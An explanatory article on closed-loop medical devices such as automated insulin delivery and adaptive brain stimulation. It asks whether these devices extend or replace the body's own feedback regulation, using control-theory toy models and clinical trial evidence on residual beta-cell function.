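# Closed-loop medical devices and the body's own regulation: extension, replacement and the human role

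## Feedback in the body and feedback in the device

A closed-loop medical device measures something in a patient's body, uses an algorithm to choose a response and delivers it without waiting for a person. The most widely used example connects a glucose sensor to an insulin pump for people with diabetes. Some pacemakers, ventilators and brain stimulators work the same way. *Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation* (Marks, van Rheede and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition from the international standard for such equipment, which says that the device automatically adjusts or maintains a bodily variable by delivering or removing energy or matter, using feedback from a sensor on the body.

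Like a closed-loop device, the body regulates itself by feedback. This raises the questions of whether the device extends the patient's own regulation or replaces it, and what the patient still has to do and is responsible for. Answering them requires a clear definition of a feedback loop and a statement of which loop in the patient is meant.

### The parts of a loop

The physiologist Billman (2020) explains in *Homeostasis* that a feedback system uses information about the results of past actions to control the next action. Negative feedback opposes change, as in a room controlled by a thermostat. A thermometer (the sensor) measures the temperature, the thermostat compares the reading with the temperature someone has chosen (the target, or set point), and a heater or cooler acts to reduce the difference (the error). The thermometer then measures the new temperature, and the cycle repeats.

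The reflex that steadies blood pressure works in much the same way. Arterial pressure is the product of three quantities:

pressure = blood pumped per beat × beats per minute × resistance of the vessels

so the body can correct it through any of them. Receptors in the aorta and the carotid arteries fire faster as pressure rises. Their signals reach a cluster of nerve cells in the brainstem, the nucleus tractus solitarius, which Billman likens to the thermostat. If pressure climbs, the brainstem strengthens the nerve signals that slow the heart and weakens those that speed it up and narrow the vessels. Pressure falls. If pressure drops, everything runs the other way. All this happens from beat to beat, and the person notices none of it.

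The body also regulates blood glucose through a feedback loop. After a meal, beta cells in the pancreas respond to rising blood glucose by releasing more insulin, which moves glucose into muscle and fat and promotes its storage as glycogen. As blood glucose falls, the beta cells release less insulin. Between meals, alpha cells in the pancreas release more glucagon, a hormone that makes the liver break down glycogen and release glucose into the blood. Both hormones are always present, so the body controls glucose by shifting the balance between them.

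The engineer's diagram of a feedback loop fits the pancreas only loosely, according to Bich, Mossio and Soto (2020) in *Glycemia Regulation*. The pancreas is both sensor and controller, and physiologists infer that it also compares glucose with a target, though they cannot identify a separate part that does this. The target is even harder to find. A machine's designer sets its target and a component stores it, but it is unclear what process sets an organism's normal range, and debatable whether any part of the body records it. *Population correlations do not support the existence of set points* goes further and rejects the idea of a set point for blood glucose. The dispute has practical relevance because a device's target is a number that somebody entered or approved, while the body's "target" may be just a convenient description of where glucose tends to settle.

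### Homeostasis and allostasis

The American physiologist Walter Cannon coined "homeostasis" in the 1920s for the self-regulation that keeps a living thing's internal conditions stable while its surroundings change. He chose the Greek for "similar" over the Greek for "same" because he meant a range, not a fixed value. The range can also move: during exercise, the blood pressure reflex keeps working but shifts to a higher operating point, so heart rate and pressure rise together and the muscles get the oxygen they need.

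Negative feedback alone can act only after something has gone wrong. Feedforward control acts earlier, on information about the disturbance. Billman gives the example of a furnace that starts when a window opens in winter, before the room has cooled. The body also uses feedforward control. Ramsay and Woods (2014) describe, in *Clarifying the Roles of Homeostasis and Allostasis in Physiological Regulation*, how animals that expect a meal release insulin before they eat, which blunts the rise in glucose that follows.

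Allostasis is regulation that anticipates need. Sterling and Eyer introduced the term in 1988 to mean stability through change. In *Allostasis* (2012), Sterling again argued that correcting errors after the fact is inefficient, so the brain predicts what the body will require and prepares for it. This includes behaviour, as when an animal moves to a warmer place before it gets cold. Critics reply that the new word adds nothing. Ramsay and Woods point out that Cannon never required an invariant set point, and that many physiologists now count learned anticipation as part of homeostasis. The dispute is largely about vocabulary. Both sides accept that a healthy body anticipates meals, and an insulin pump has the most trouble keeping up at mealtimes.

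### One cycle of automated insulin delivery

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the beta cells. An automated insulin delivery system replaces their feedback loop with a manufactured one consisting of a glucose sensor, an algorithm and a pump. Unlike the pancreas, the system can be divided into these parts, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews as separate products and different companies may make.

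The Omnipod 5, an insulin pump that sticks to the skin, repeats the same cycle every five minutes. A sensor under the skin measures glucose in the fluid between the cells and sends the reading to an algorithm. The algorithm predicts glucose over the next 60 minutes and compares the forecast with a target, which the user can set between 110 and 150 mg/dL. The pump then delivers a tiny dose of insulin, or none. If the target is 110 and the reading is 150 and rising, the forecast is well above the target and the pump delivers more. If the reading is 150 but falling fast, the forecast may fall below the target and the pump delivers less or none. Five minutes later, the algorithm makes a new forecast from a reading that reflects the insulin doses of the past hour or two and whatever the person has eaten or done.

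In randomised trials in adults, such systems raised time in range, the share of time that glucose spends between 70 and 180 mg/dL, by 9 to 18 percentage points over the comparison treatment, according to Royston, Hovorka and Boughton (2025), in *Closed-loop therapy*. But they are slow. Glucose in the tissue fluid lags behind glucose in the blood, and insulin under the skin takes 10 to 15 minutes to start acting and one to two hours to peak, as Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*. A dose given only after the sensor detects the rise in glucose from a meal therefore comes later than it should.

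For this reason, every approved system that Royston and colleagues review is a hybrid. The user has to announce meals, usually by entering the carbohydrates and giving a dose before eating, whereas a fully closed loop would not need these announcements. The iLet requires only a rough meal size. In control theory, the announcement is feedforward, which means the patient has to provide the anticipation that a healthy body provides automatically.

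The pancreas can lower glucose with insulin and raise it with glucagon, but a standard pump carries only insulin, so when glucose falls the pump can only stop delivery. Researchers are testing pumps that deliver both hormones. In one comparison, the two-hormone version of the iLet kept users' glucose in the target range 79% of the time, against 72% for insulin alone, though some people who received glucagon had nausea and reactions at the infusion site.

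### Adaptive deep brain stimulation

For Parkinson's disease, surgeons implant electrodes deep in the brain, and a conventional stimulator sends constant pulses through them. An adaptive stimulator also measures the power of the beta rhythm (roughly 13 to 30 cycles a second), which tends to be high when movement is slow, and compares it with thresholds that a clinician has set. With a single threshold, stimulation increases when beta power is above it and decreases when beta power is below it. With two, stimulation increases above the upper threshold, decreases below the lower one and holds steady in between. In the main trial that Marks and colleagues report, the two-threshold version increased "on" time, when medication and stimulation keep symptoms under control, by 1.3 hours a day compared with constant stimulation. An insulin pump and a pancreas both regulate blood glucose, but beta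 power is a marker of the disease, and the target of this loop has no obvious counterpart in healthy regulation.

### How the algorithm chooses a dose

The oldest method in wide use is proportional-integral-derivative control, or PID. If *e* is the current error (measured glucose minus target), the rule is

dose = *K*₁ × *e* + *K*₂ × (sum of past errors) + *K*₃ × (change in *e* since the last reading)

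where the three *K*s are constants that set how strongly each term counts. The proportional term responds to the present, so that an error of 50 mg/dL brings more insulin than an error of 20. The integral term deals with errors that persist. A patient with an infection needs more insulin than usual, and glucose may sit 20 above target for hours while the proportional term prescribes the same inadequate dose each time; the sum of past errors keeps growing, and the dose grows with it until the gap closes. The derivative term takes account of direction, because 160 and rising calls for more insulin than 160 and falling. PID is simple and easy to inspect. It is also reactive, and it does badly with meals for the reason already given.

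Model predictive control uses a mathematical model of how a person's glucose responds to insulin and food. At each cycle, the algorithm tests possible series of doses on the model, picks the one that keeps predicted glucose closest to target over the coming hour or more, and delivers only the first dose. It then repeats the process with the next reading. It can therefore respond to a predicted rise in glucose before it happens. Its performance depends on the model's accuracy, which a change in the person's insulin sensitivity or daily habits can reduce.

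Al-Dhaleai and colleagues describe a randomised crossover trial that set the two methods against each other. Predictive control kept people in range 74.4% of the time and PID 63.7%, with no significant difference in time below 70 mg/dL. That looks decisive until one turns to the products. In a network meta-analysis of 28 randomised trials, which the same review cites, the highest time in range among the hybrid systems went to Medtronic's MiniMed 780G, a PID device, ahead of the predictive Control-IQ. The 780G permits a target of 100 mg/dL and Control-IQ goes no lower than 112.5, and lower targets tend to go with more time in range. So tuning and targets may well count for as much as the family to which an algorithm belongs. (A further family, fuzzy logic, encodes clinicians' rules of thumb as graded if-then statements.)

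### Which devices learn

Machine learning can enter a loop at several points, and the term "AI-driven" does not specify which. It may interpret the signal or forecast where it is heading. Lu and Miao (2026), in *Closed-loop neuromodulation*, distinguish this decoding step, where machine learning is now common, from the control decision, which a plain threshold or a PID rule often makes. Machine learning may also help tune the device, with software analysing recorded data elsewhere and people loading better settings into it. It may also choose the dose, as a neural network did in a pilot crossover trial that gave stronger evidence of efficiency than of better control. The network used a sixth of the computation of an established predictive algorithm and kept people in range 86.1% of the time, against 87.5% for the established algorithm.

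The insulin systems in clinical use mostly adapt in a modest sense, as the comparison by Royston and colleagues makes plain.

| System | Control method | What adapts with use | Target (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CamAPS FX | Predictive | Overall insulin need, daily and mealtime patterns | 80–200 |
| Diabeloop DBLG1 | Predictive in style, with machine learning | Short- and long-term settings, meal doses | 100–130 |
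| iLet | Linked algorithms for background insulin, corrections and meals | Overall need, meal doses | 110, 120 or 130 |
| MiniMed 780G | PID, allowing for insulin already given | Overall need | 100, 110 or 120 |
| Omnipod 5 | Predictive | Background rate, recalculated for each new pump | 110–150 |
| Control-IQ | Predictive | Nothing | 112.5–160 |

In the Omnipod 5, "learning" means that the system re-estimates a background insulin rate from recent insulin use. It does not change the manufacturer's rule for turning a forecast into a dose. Control-IQ uses rates and sensitivities that the user or clinician has entered, and does not re-estimate the background rate.

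Brain and nerve stimulators are simpler still. When Marks and colleagues surveyed those on the market in 2025, none had AI built into the implant. The RNS System, which the FDA approved for epilepsy in 2013, monitors for patterns that precede or begin a seizure and delivers brief pulses when a measured feature crosses a threshold. Some of its thresholds are adjusted to the patient's recent baseline using a fixed formula.

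### Where closed loops have reached patients

Marks and colleagues estimate that more than a million people now rely on automated insulin delivery, and no other adaptive loop of this kind has been researched as much. Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, searched the ClinicalTrials.gov registry up to the end of April 2026 and found 8,532 trials involving AI. In 184 of them, about 2%, the system could change treatment without a person reviewing each decision. Of these, 125 concerned glucose and ten concerned anaesthesia and sedation. The rest included trials of oxygen for premature infants, mechanical ventilation, drugs that maintain blood pressure during surgery, and stimulation after stroke.

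Rokach argues that closed loops take hold where one stable signal can serve as continuous feedback, such as glucose, oxygen saturation or depth of anaesthesia. Most of medicine has no comparable signal. This explanation fits these examples, although diabetes also had decades of control engineering and an established route to FDA approval.

One trial hands over much more control than the others. It compares experienced anaesthetists with a reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns from the results of its earlier choices. During surgical abortion, the algorithm decides the sedative doses itself. According to Rokach, it keeps adjusting how it chooses doses as the patient responds. If so, it differs in kind from the Omnipod, which recalculates a background rate.

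Language models did most of the sorting, so the counts are approximate. They cover research rather than use, and they leave out any loop whose registry entry does not mention AI, so most work on pacemakers will be missing.

### Two meanings of "the patient's own feedback"

A person who is cold shivers and may also put on a coat. Both responses are negative feedback, with a sensor, a comparison and an action that reduces the error, but shivering is involuntary, while putting on a coat is a decision. Billman makes this distinction within the body's higher levels of control, where some interventions are conscious and others, such as the shift of the blood pressure reflex during exercise, are not.

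"The patient's own feedback" can therefore mean either the body's involuntary regulation through beta cells and pressure receptors, or the patient's own management, in which someone notices, measures, judges and acts. A device may replace one without changing the other.

An adult who has had type 1 diabetes for twenty years lost the use of their beta cells long before getting an insulin pump. In the meantime, the patient has run the whole feedback loop by hand, checking their glucose, comparing it with the clinic's recommended number, working out a dose, injecting it and checking again. Automated insulin delivery therefore takes over most of this work from the patient rather than from the beta cells, and it still depends on the liver, muscle and fat to respond to the insulin. A pacemaker, by contrast, takes over an involuntary function that the patient never managed by hand.

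Adaptive brain stimulation is a different case. With a conventional stimulator, a clinician adjusts the settings at visits, and the patient may make small changes with a handheld controller, which is tiresome during the day and hardly possible during sleep. An adaptive stimulator makes those adjustments itself, so the clinician and patient move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", where they set limits and monitor the device.

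The claim that an insulin pump replaces the patient's feedback is largely right if it refers to the calculations the patient used to do before meals, although hybrid systems still require the patient to enter each meal. It is wrong if it refers to the beta cells, because they failed before the pump was introduced. A fully closed loop would also remove the need to enter meals, but in a patient whose beta cells have gone, it would replace no more physiology than a hybrid system does.

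## What happens when two controllers act on one body

In a patient who has lost their beta cells, an insulin pump is the only automatic source of insulin. Other closed-loop devices act alongside the body's own regulation. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), a guidance document for manufacturers, covers ventilators that adjust a patient's oxygen, infusions that steady blood pressure and machines that warm or cool the body. Many patients on these devices still have a drive to breathe, a blood pressure reflex and the ability to shiver, so the body and the device regulate the same variable, each towards its own target.

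The guidance uses the term "patient transfer element" for the patient's response to whatever the device delivers. This suits a designer, who needs to know what a dose will do, but it combines the passive part of the response with the body's own regulation. Only the regulation is relevant to whether a device extends or replaces anything. The toy model below separates the two. Its numbers are invented, have no units and describe no particular organ.

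### Sharing the work

Suppose that some disturbance would push a level y up to 12 if nothing corrected it. The body lowers the level by k_b × (y − 5) and the device lowers it by k_d × (y − 6). The 5 and the 6 are the two targets. The two k's are gains, which set how strongly each controller responds to a given error; for an insulin pump, *Engineering signal transduction for closed-loop gene and cell therapies* defines the gain as the change in insulin delivery that a given glucose deviation produces. The level settles where

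y = 12 − k_b(y − 5) − k_d(y − 6)

which rearranges to

y = (12 + 5k_b + 6k_d) / (1 + k_b + k_d)

With k_b = 1 and no device, the level y is 8.5 and the body's effort, k_b(y − 5), is 3.5. Adding a device with k_d = 4 lowers y to 6.83. The device contributes 3.33, and the body's effort falls to 1.83.

Regulation has improved, and the body is doing about half of what it did before. The device therefore both extends the body's regulation and partly replaces it. In the model, total correction rose by 1.67 (from 3.5 to 5.17) while the body's part fell by the same amount, so half of the device's output was new correction and the other half displaced correction that the body had been supplying.

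When a device lowers the level by some amount D, the body's own effort falls by k_b × D, where k_b measures how strongly the body responds to a change in the level. Total correction must still rise by D, so the device has to supply (1 + k_b) × D. The share of its output that only replaces effort the body has stopped making is therefore k_b / (1 + k_b), however strong the device is. This share is larger when the body regulates itself better. It is zero when k_b = 0, as in type 1 diabetes once the beta cells have gone, a half when k_b = 1, and four fifths when k_b = 4.

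Although the body makes less effort, its capacity is unchanged, with a gain of 1 throughout. When the device is switched off, the level returns to 8.5 and the body's effort to 3.5.

*Proportional Insulin Infusion in Closed-Loop Control of Blood Glucose* (Grasman, Callender and Mensink, 2017) models an insulin pump that follows the same rule as the pancreas. Both release insulin in proportion to how far glucose exceeds the same threshold. If β is the gain of the pancreas and ρ that of the pump, the pump always supplies the fraction ρ / (ρ + β) of the insulin. Grasman and colleagues compare this to an electric bicycle, whose motor adds to the rider's pedalling.

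In the case Grasman and colleagues worked through, the pancreas responds with about a quarter of its healthy strength, and a rice meal raises glucose to 12.8 mmol/L (about 230 mg/dL). Adding a pump with the same gain as the weakened pancreas lowers the peak to 9.7 mmol/L (about 175 mg/dL), and the pump supplies half the insulin. Since the pancreas responds only to glucose above 3 mmol/L, these figures imply that the pump also reduces the pancreas's output at the peak by about a third. If the pancreas's own gain, β, fell to zero, the pump's share would rise to 100% without any change to its program, so the same rule covers every stage from partial assistance to full replacement. Grasman and colleagues fitted the model to averaged readings from 23 people without diabetes. They did not test the rule on patients, and they assumed that the pump's insulin reaches the blood immediately.

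### A device that keeps correcting

The integral term in PID control, which sums past errors, removes the shortfall that a proportional term leaves by itself. If the device in the toy model raises its output a little each cycle when y is above 6 and lowers it when y is below 6, y can settle only at 6, where the body's effort is 1 and the device's is 5.

Desai, Parimi and Singh (2026) prove in *Feedback, condensation and induced confounding* that, in general, the level at which a system settles depends on the controller's gain under proportional control but not with integral action. With integral action, the gain affects only how the system moves around that level. A clinician who turned up the gain of a device with integral action would change the speed of correction, but not the final level or how much work was left to the body.

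The device's target now determines how much the body contributes. Lowering it from 6 to 5, the same as the body's, reduces the body's effort to 0, and the device supplies 7. Lowering it to 4 puts the level below the body's target. If the body can raise the level, its effort becomes −1, and the device has to supply 9, of which 1 cancels the body's effort.

Integral action also changes how the body and the device share the response to new disturbances. If the disturbance grows from 12 to 15 with the proportional device, the body offsets 0.5 of the extra 3, the device offsets 2, and the level rises by the remaining 0.5. With the integral device and a target of 6, the level returns to 6 and the body's effort returns to 1, so the device offsets all of the extra 3.

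This makes the level a poor guide to the state of the body's own regulation. If the body's controller failed completely, the integral device would raise its output from 5 to 6 and the level would stay the same, so the loss would show only in the device's output. Clinicians can use this output to assess the body. *Theoretical basis for the use of non-invasive thermal measurements* describes a way to estimate how much heat patients produce while doctors cool them after a cardiac arrest. Once body temperature is stable, the estimate comes from the temperature of the water in the cooling device, which is colder when the patient produces more heat.

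### Two integral controllers with different targets

Suppose the body's controller also has integral action, so that it keeps adjusting until the level is 5, while the device keeps adjusting until it is 6. No level satisfies both, so the system has no steady state.

If each controller changes its output by 0.2 times its error per cycle, the level settles at 5.5, halfway between the two targets, and looks stable even though the outputs keep changing. The level is too high for the body, which raises its output by 0.1 each cycle, and too low for the device, which lowers its output by the same amount. If both outputs start at 3.25, the device's reaches zero after 33 cycles. The body then controls the level alone and brings it to 5, with an output of 7.

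If the body cannot supply more than 5, the outcome is different. The body reaches its maximum first, after 18 cycles, and the device settles the level at 6 with an output of only 1. The controller that has not reached its limit determines the final level. In this case the device's display would suggest complete success, because the level would be exactly on target, even though the body was working at its maximum.

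Engineers know the problem from power grids, where many generators help hold one frequency. Dörfler and Grammatico (2016), in *Gather-and-broadcast frequency control in power systems*, consider generators that each integrate the deviation from target shown on their own frequency meter. A meter that reads slightly wrong has the same effect as a slightly different target. They prove that the grid can settle at a common frequency only if there is a single integral controller or all the meters have the same error. According to *Robust Decentralized Secondary Frequency Control in Power Systems* (2017), arbitrarily small meter errors are enough to cause trouble. Giving a device the body's own target would therefore not fully solve the problem, because a sensor that reads slightly high lowers the device's effective target.

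The standard remedy in power grids is to integrate the error at one site and divide the correction among the generators in fixed shares. A pancreas cannot be connected to such a scheme, but a designer can leave integral action out of the device, as Grasman and colleagues do, and accept a level that stops short of the target. The problem's frequency in patients is uncertain, because it arises only if the body integrates its own error towards a definite target, and physiologists dispute whether glucose has one.

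### Limits on what a device can deliver

Like the toy device, which can only push the level down, a standard insulin pump can only lower glucose, and it cannot take insulin back. Control methods that assume equal freedom in both directions do not carry over, because insulin infusion is "inherently one-sided" (*Glycemic Safety Tube*, 2026). After an overdose, the pump's best response is to stop delivering insulin, and the liver or food has to raise glucose again. Even a patient who makes no insulin therefore still helps regulate glucose by raising it.

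Output limits also interact badly with integral action. Suppose the device can deliver at most 3 and the disturbance is 12. The level settles at 7, one above the device's target, and the sum of past errors keeps growing even though the device is already at its limit. If each cycle adds 0.2, then after ten cycles the algorithm computes an output of 5 while the device still delivers 3. Now the disturbance drops to 8. The level falls to 5, below target, but the device keeps running at full output for another ten cycles, until the accumulated excess is gone. Engineers call this integrator wind-up, and *Physical AI* (2026) describes the large overshoot it causes. The opposite error can occur in a pump that has stopped because glucose is low. If its algorithm keeps summing the negative errors, the pump will restart too late after the next meal.

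The usual precaution is to stop the sum from growing while the device is at a limit. Many insulin algorithms also impose deliberate limits. *Coming of age*, a review of the artificial pancreas, lists safety modules that cap the delivery rate or the amount of insulin still active in the body, or suspend delivery when glucose is low or falling. While a cap is in force, the device no longer holds its target. Desai and colleagues show that a system with a saturated integrator behaves like one under proportional control, so the level it settles at again depends on the gains, including the body's.

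### Delay

So far every correction has worked at once. Let e be the distance from the target, and let the controllers remove a fraction K of it per cycle, but on the basis of a reading that is one cycle old:

e(t+1) = e(t) − K × e(t−1)

If two controllers respond to the same outdated reading, their gains add. The table shows how a sudden error of 10 changes over time with one controller and with two, each with a gain of 0.6.

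| Cycle | One controller (K = 0.6) | Two controllers (K = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | −2 |
| 3 | −2 | −14 |
| 4 | −4.4 | −11.6 |
| 5 | −3.2 | 5.2 |
| 6 | −0.6 | 19.1 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 12.9 |
| 8 | 1.7 | −10.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −25.5 |

Either controller would work alone, but together they produce swings that grow without end. If the error is multiplied by a constant z each cycle, then z² − z + K = 0. When K is above ¼, the roots are complex, so the error oscillates. The roots have magnitude √K, so the swings shrink if K is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

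Delay destabilizes the two controllers. With up-to-date readings, they would together turn an error of 10 into −2, then 0.4, and the system would remain stable for any combined gain K below 2. One cycle of delay lowers that limit to 1, and two cycles lower it to about 0.62, which leaves hardly any margin even for one controller with a gain of 0.6. The average level does not reveal the instability. Desai and colleagues describe an over-tuned digital thermostat whose settling point stays the same while the valve and the room temperature swing more and more widely.

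Insulin pumps face long delays. Insulin acts slowly, the lag between blood and tissue glucose can reach 15 minutes, and the sensor may add its own delay, according to *Artificial Pancreas or Novel Beta-Cell Replacement Therapies*. If a correction acted all at once after an hour, or twelve five-minute cycles, the ceiling on K in the toy model would be about 0.13. This figure is only an illustration, because real insulin acts gradually and real algorithms allow for the delay, but longer delays do call for smaller corrections. *A Hybrid Automata Approach for Monitoring the Patient in the Loop* attributes most systems' cautious dosing to insulin's late action.

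The main way to allow for the delay is to track insulin that the pump has delivered but that has not finished working. *Closed loop insulin delivery* notes that insulin delivered under the skin stays active for a long time. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* uses a dosing rule that divides the glucose error by the drop that one unit causes, then subtracts this active insulin, with further terms for food and exercise. If a patient's glucose is 190 mg/dL, the target is 110 and each unit lowers it by 40, correcting the error takes 2 units. If 1.5 units are still active, only 0.5 remain to be given. The patient can also be the second controller in such a loop. A patient who sees a high reading and injects a correction by hand while the pump is already correcting adds to the total gain, and the algorithm cannot subtract an injection it has no record of.

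Delay and one-way action together limit what any dosing rule can achieve. A larger dose lowers the peak after a meal but deepens the trough that follows. *Optimal Responses to Constrained Bolus Inputs to Models of T1D* (2022) reports a proof by Townsend and Seron that, in a standard glucose model with single pulses of insulin, lowering the peak beyond a certain point causes hypoglycaemia. The paper extends the analysis to a second model. Faster insulin or an earlier dose can shift this limit, but better tuning cannot remove it. Announcing a meal is so valuable because it allows an earlier dose.

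A ventilator and the body's breathing reflex can oscillate together. Researchers describe the stability of breathing by its loop gain, which is how much breathing changes in response to carbon dioxide in the blood, multiplied by how much carbon dioxide changes in response to breathing. *Central sleep apnea* explains that a high loop gain makes breathing alternately overshoot and undershoot. It cautions that the concept assumes a linear system, while breathing is not linear, especially when it stops. A ventilator that assists each breath moves more air for the same drive from the brain, so it multiplies the loop gain.

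Meza and colleagues (1998), in *Susceptibility to Periodic Breathing with Assisted Ventilation During Sleep in Normal Subjects*, studied periodic breathing in sleepers with healthy breathing who were on assisted ventilation. They predicted that it would begin once the ventilator's pressure exceeded what the person's lungs and chest need for an ordinary unassisted breath. Above that pressure, the ventilator moves more air than the sleeper would have breathed alone.

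A second controller can also make a loop more stable if it is fast. If the body in the earlier example (k_b = 1) responds immediately, while an integral device works from a reading one cycle old, the body cancels half of any change in the level that the device causes. A device with an integral gain of 1.2 per cycle, which would be unstable alone, then behaves as though its gain were 0.6 and remains stable. If a drug or an illness abolished the reflex, the device would begin to oscillate at the same settings. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider hazards of this sort, including changes in a patient's response over time, delays in that response and other closed-loop devices on the same patient.

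### What the model leaves out

Real responses are nonlinear. In a model that Marks and colleagues reproduce, based on data from people with Parkinson's disease, increases in stimulation above about 1.75 milliamps reduce beta power by progressively smaller amounts, so the effective gain depends on the stimulation level. The toy model also leaves out anticipation by the body or a forecasting algorithm. It has only one variable, whereas an anaesthetic both deepens sedation and lowers blood pressure.

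The two-controller model fits adaptive brain stimulation badly because beta power has no obvious healthy target, so there may be no second controller. The model fits breathing, temperature and blood pressure much better, as well as glucose in people whose pancreatic beta cells still partly work.

The model's most consequential simplification is that k_b never changes, so the body's controller works as well after a year of low effort as it did at the start. A real controller might weaken from disuse or recover with rest.

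### Four relations to test

A device can relate to the body's controller in four ways, three of which appeared in the cases above. The fourth, support, arises when the body is overloaded. Suppose the body can supply an effort of at most 2. Without help, it works at that limit, leaves the level at 10, and cannot respond to any further disturbance. A proportional device with k_d = 4 lowers the level to 6.83 and the body's effort to 1.83. The body is then below its limit and can respond again, for disturbances up to 13.

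| Relation | What the body's controller does with the device on | Example in the toy model |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | Responds to disturbances as well as before, or better | A body at its ceiling of 2 drops to 1.83 and can respond again |
| Unloading | Still responds, but with less effort | Effort falls from 3.5 to 1.83 |
| Silencing | Produces no output | Integral device with target 5: effort is 0 |
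| Opposing | Pushes the level the other way | Integral device with target 4: effort is −1 |

Distinguishing support from unloading in a patient requires measuring how much the body's controller is putting out and how much that output changes when something disturbs the regulated level. Measuring output alone would not be enough, because it falls in both cases.

In principle, it is easy to recognise when a device silences the body's own controller or when the body opposes the device. *Inherent vs. Induced Loop Gain Abnormalities in Obstructive Sleep Apnea* explains that during non-REM sleep, the drive to breathe ceases if carbon dioxide falls only 3 to 6 mmHg below its usual level. A ventilator that moves slightly too much air can therefore silence that drive. Patients shiver when a machine cools them below their own set point. *Comparison of cooling methods to induce and maintain normo- and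 hypothermia* reports a trial in which the devices that cooled more strongly caused shivering more often.

The relation between a device and the body's own regulation can change with the target that a clinician or patient enters. In the toy model, with only the target changed, the same integral device reduces the body's regulatory effort at 6, stops it at 5 and meets opposition from the body at 4.

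## Evidence on what happens to the body's own regulation

Unlike the toy model's controller, real tissue can waste when idle or recover when rested. Researchers can use a switch-off test to find out which has happened. They measure how strongly the body responds to a disturbance, let the device run for weeks or months, then remove or bypass it and measure again. The test needs a comparison group because many of these patients have a disease that would have weakened the body's own controller even without the device.

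### Steroid drugs as the comparison case

The best-known failure of a switch-off test involves a drug. The body regulates cortisol, a hormone it needs to withstand illness and injury, through a chain of glands. The hypothalamus in the brain signals the pituitary gland to release the hormone ACTH, which makes the adrenal glands produce cortisol. Cortisol in turn inhibits the hypothalamus and pituitary.

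Prednisolone, a steroid that many people take for asthma or arthritis, acts on the same receptors as cortisol. At the usual doses, its effect exceeds what the body's feedback loop normally maintains, so the pituitary releases less ACTH and the adrenal glands make little cortisol. The toy model's controller also reduced its output when the device held the level at or below the body's target.

The toy controller went straight back to full effort when the supply stopped, but the adrenal glands may be unable to, because ACTH also maintains the tissue of the adrenal cortex, which shrinks after weeks without it. A patient who stops suddenly after months of steroid treatment may be unable to make enough cortisol to survive a serious infection. Doctors therefore lower the dose in steps. They can test the glands by injecting synthetic ACTH and measuring cortisol half an hour or an hour later. Recovery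 usually takes weeks or months and sometimes more than a year, although courses shorter than three or four weeks seldom cause lasting suppression.

A steroid tablet is an open-loop treatment because its dose is fixed in advance and does not fall when the adrenal glands produce more cortisol. A device that measured the shortfall and supplied only that amount might leave the natural loop partly active. The adrenal case still shows that an outside supply can remove a controller's capacity as well as reduce its output, and that nobody may notice the loss while the supply continues.

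### Closed-loop insulin from diagnosis

Researchers can look for the same effect in the pancreas of people newly diagnosed with type 1 diabetes, because many of their beta cells still work. Beta cells make insulin by cutting a larger molecule, which also releases an equal amount of a fragment called C-peptide. Manufactured insulin contains no C-peptide, so researchers can measure what the cells produce even while a pump is delivering insulin. In the standard test, the patient drinks a liquid meal after an overnight fast and gives blood samples over the next two hours. The area under the C-peptide curve shows how much insulin the patient's own cells released in response.

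Researchers hoped that a closed loop would protect the remaining insulin-producing cells in people newly diagnosed with type 1 diabetes, because high glucose is toxic to these cells. Many patients have a "honeymoon" after diagnosis, when treatment lowers glucose and the cells partly recover. In an early exploratory study, two weeks of intensive hospital treatment raised C-peptide (a marker of the body's own insulin production) a year later, but nobody has replicated the result.

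Two randomised trials tested the idea with automated insulin delivery. CLOuD, in the UK, randomised 97 people aged 10 to 16 within three weeks of diagnosis, 51 to a hybrid closed loop and 46 to standard insulin therapy. *Effect of Tight Glycemic Control on Pancreatic Beta Cell Function* (2023) reports CLVer, an American trial of 113 people aged 7 to 17, which assigned 61 to intensive management that included automated insulin delivery and 52 to standard care with a glucose sensor. The C-peptide figures below are averages in pmol/mL.

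| | CLOuD, 12 months | CLOuD, 24 months | CLVer, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-peptide, closed loop | 0.35 (from 0.56) | 0.18 | 0.45 (from 0.57) |
| C-peptide, comparison group | 0.46 (from 0.64) | 0.24 | 0.50 (from 0.60) |
| Time in range, closed loop | 64% | 64% | 78% |
| Time in range, comparison group | 54% | 49% | 64% |

Glucose control was better with the closed loop, but the beta cells still declined. After adjustment for differences at the start, C-peptide at 12 months was lower in the closed-loop group by 0.06 in CLOuD (95% confidence interval from 0.14 lower to 0.03 higher) and by 0.01 in CLVer (from 0.11 lower to 0.10 higher). Neither trial detected any protection of the beta cells or found clear evidence that an idle pancreas deteriorates faster, though the intervals do not rule out a modestly faster decline.

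Ware, Boughton and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of 48 Months of Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery on Residual C-Peptide Secretion*, followed 81 of the CLOuD participants into a second two-year phase. By the end, fasting C-peptide had fallen to about a tenth of its starting level both with and without the closed loop. Lower C-peptide could simply mean that the pump had lowered glucose and left the beta cells less to respond to, so Ware and colleagues also divided C-peptide by glucose, which comes closer to measuring the beta cells' gain as a controller. This ratio fell from 44 to 5 with the closed loop and from 48 to 6 without it.

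Both trials have limits. CLOuD's control group could change treatment, and after two years 43% of those with data were using insulin pumps and 68% glucose sensors, which made the two groups' treatment more similar. The closed-loop group used the system for a median of 76% of the time and spent about a third of the day outside the target glucose range. Completely normal glucose might have had a different effect, but this is less likely because CLVer came closer to normal and had the same result. The probable explanation is that the immune attack on the beta cells continues whatever the glucose level.

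The CLOuD trial fits the toy model's prediction that a closed loop can hide the loss of the body's own controller. Between the first and fourth years, average glucose control in the closed-loop group changed little, while C-peptide fell by more than 90% from its starting level. Over the whole trial, daily insulin rose from 0.87 to 1.46 units per kilogram of body weight. *Trends in total daily dose and variability of insulin requirements*, a later analysis of CLOuD, notes that insulin needs typically rise as the patient's own production declines. Puberty also raises them, so the dose is an imprecise measure of how much insulin production the patient has lost.

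### The defences against low glucose

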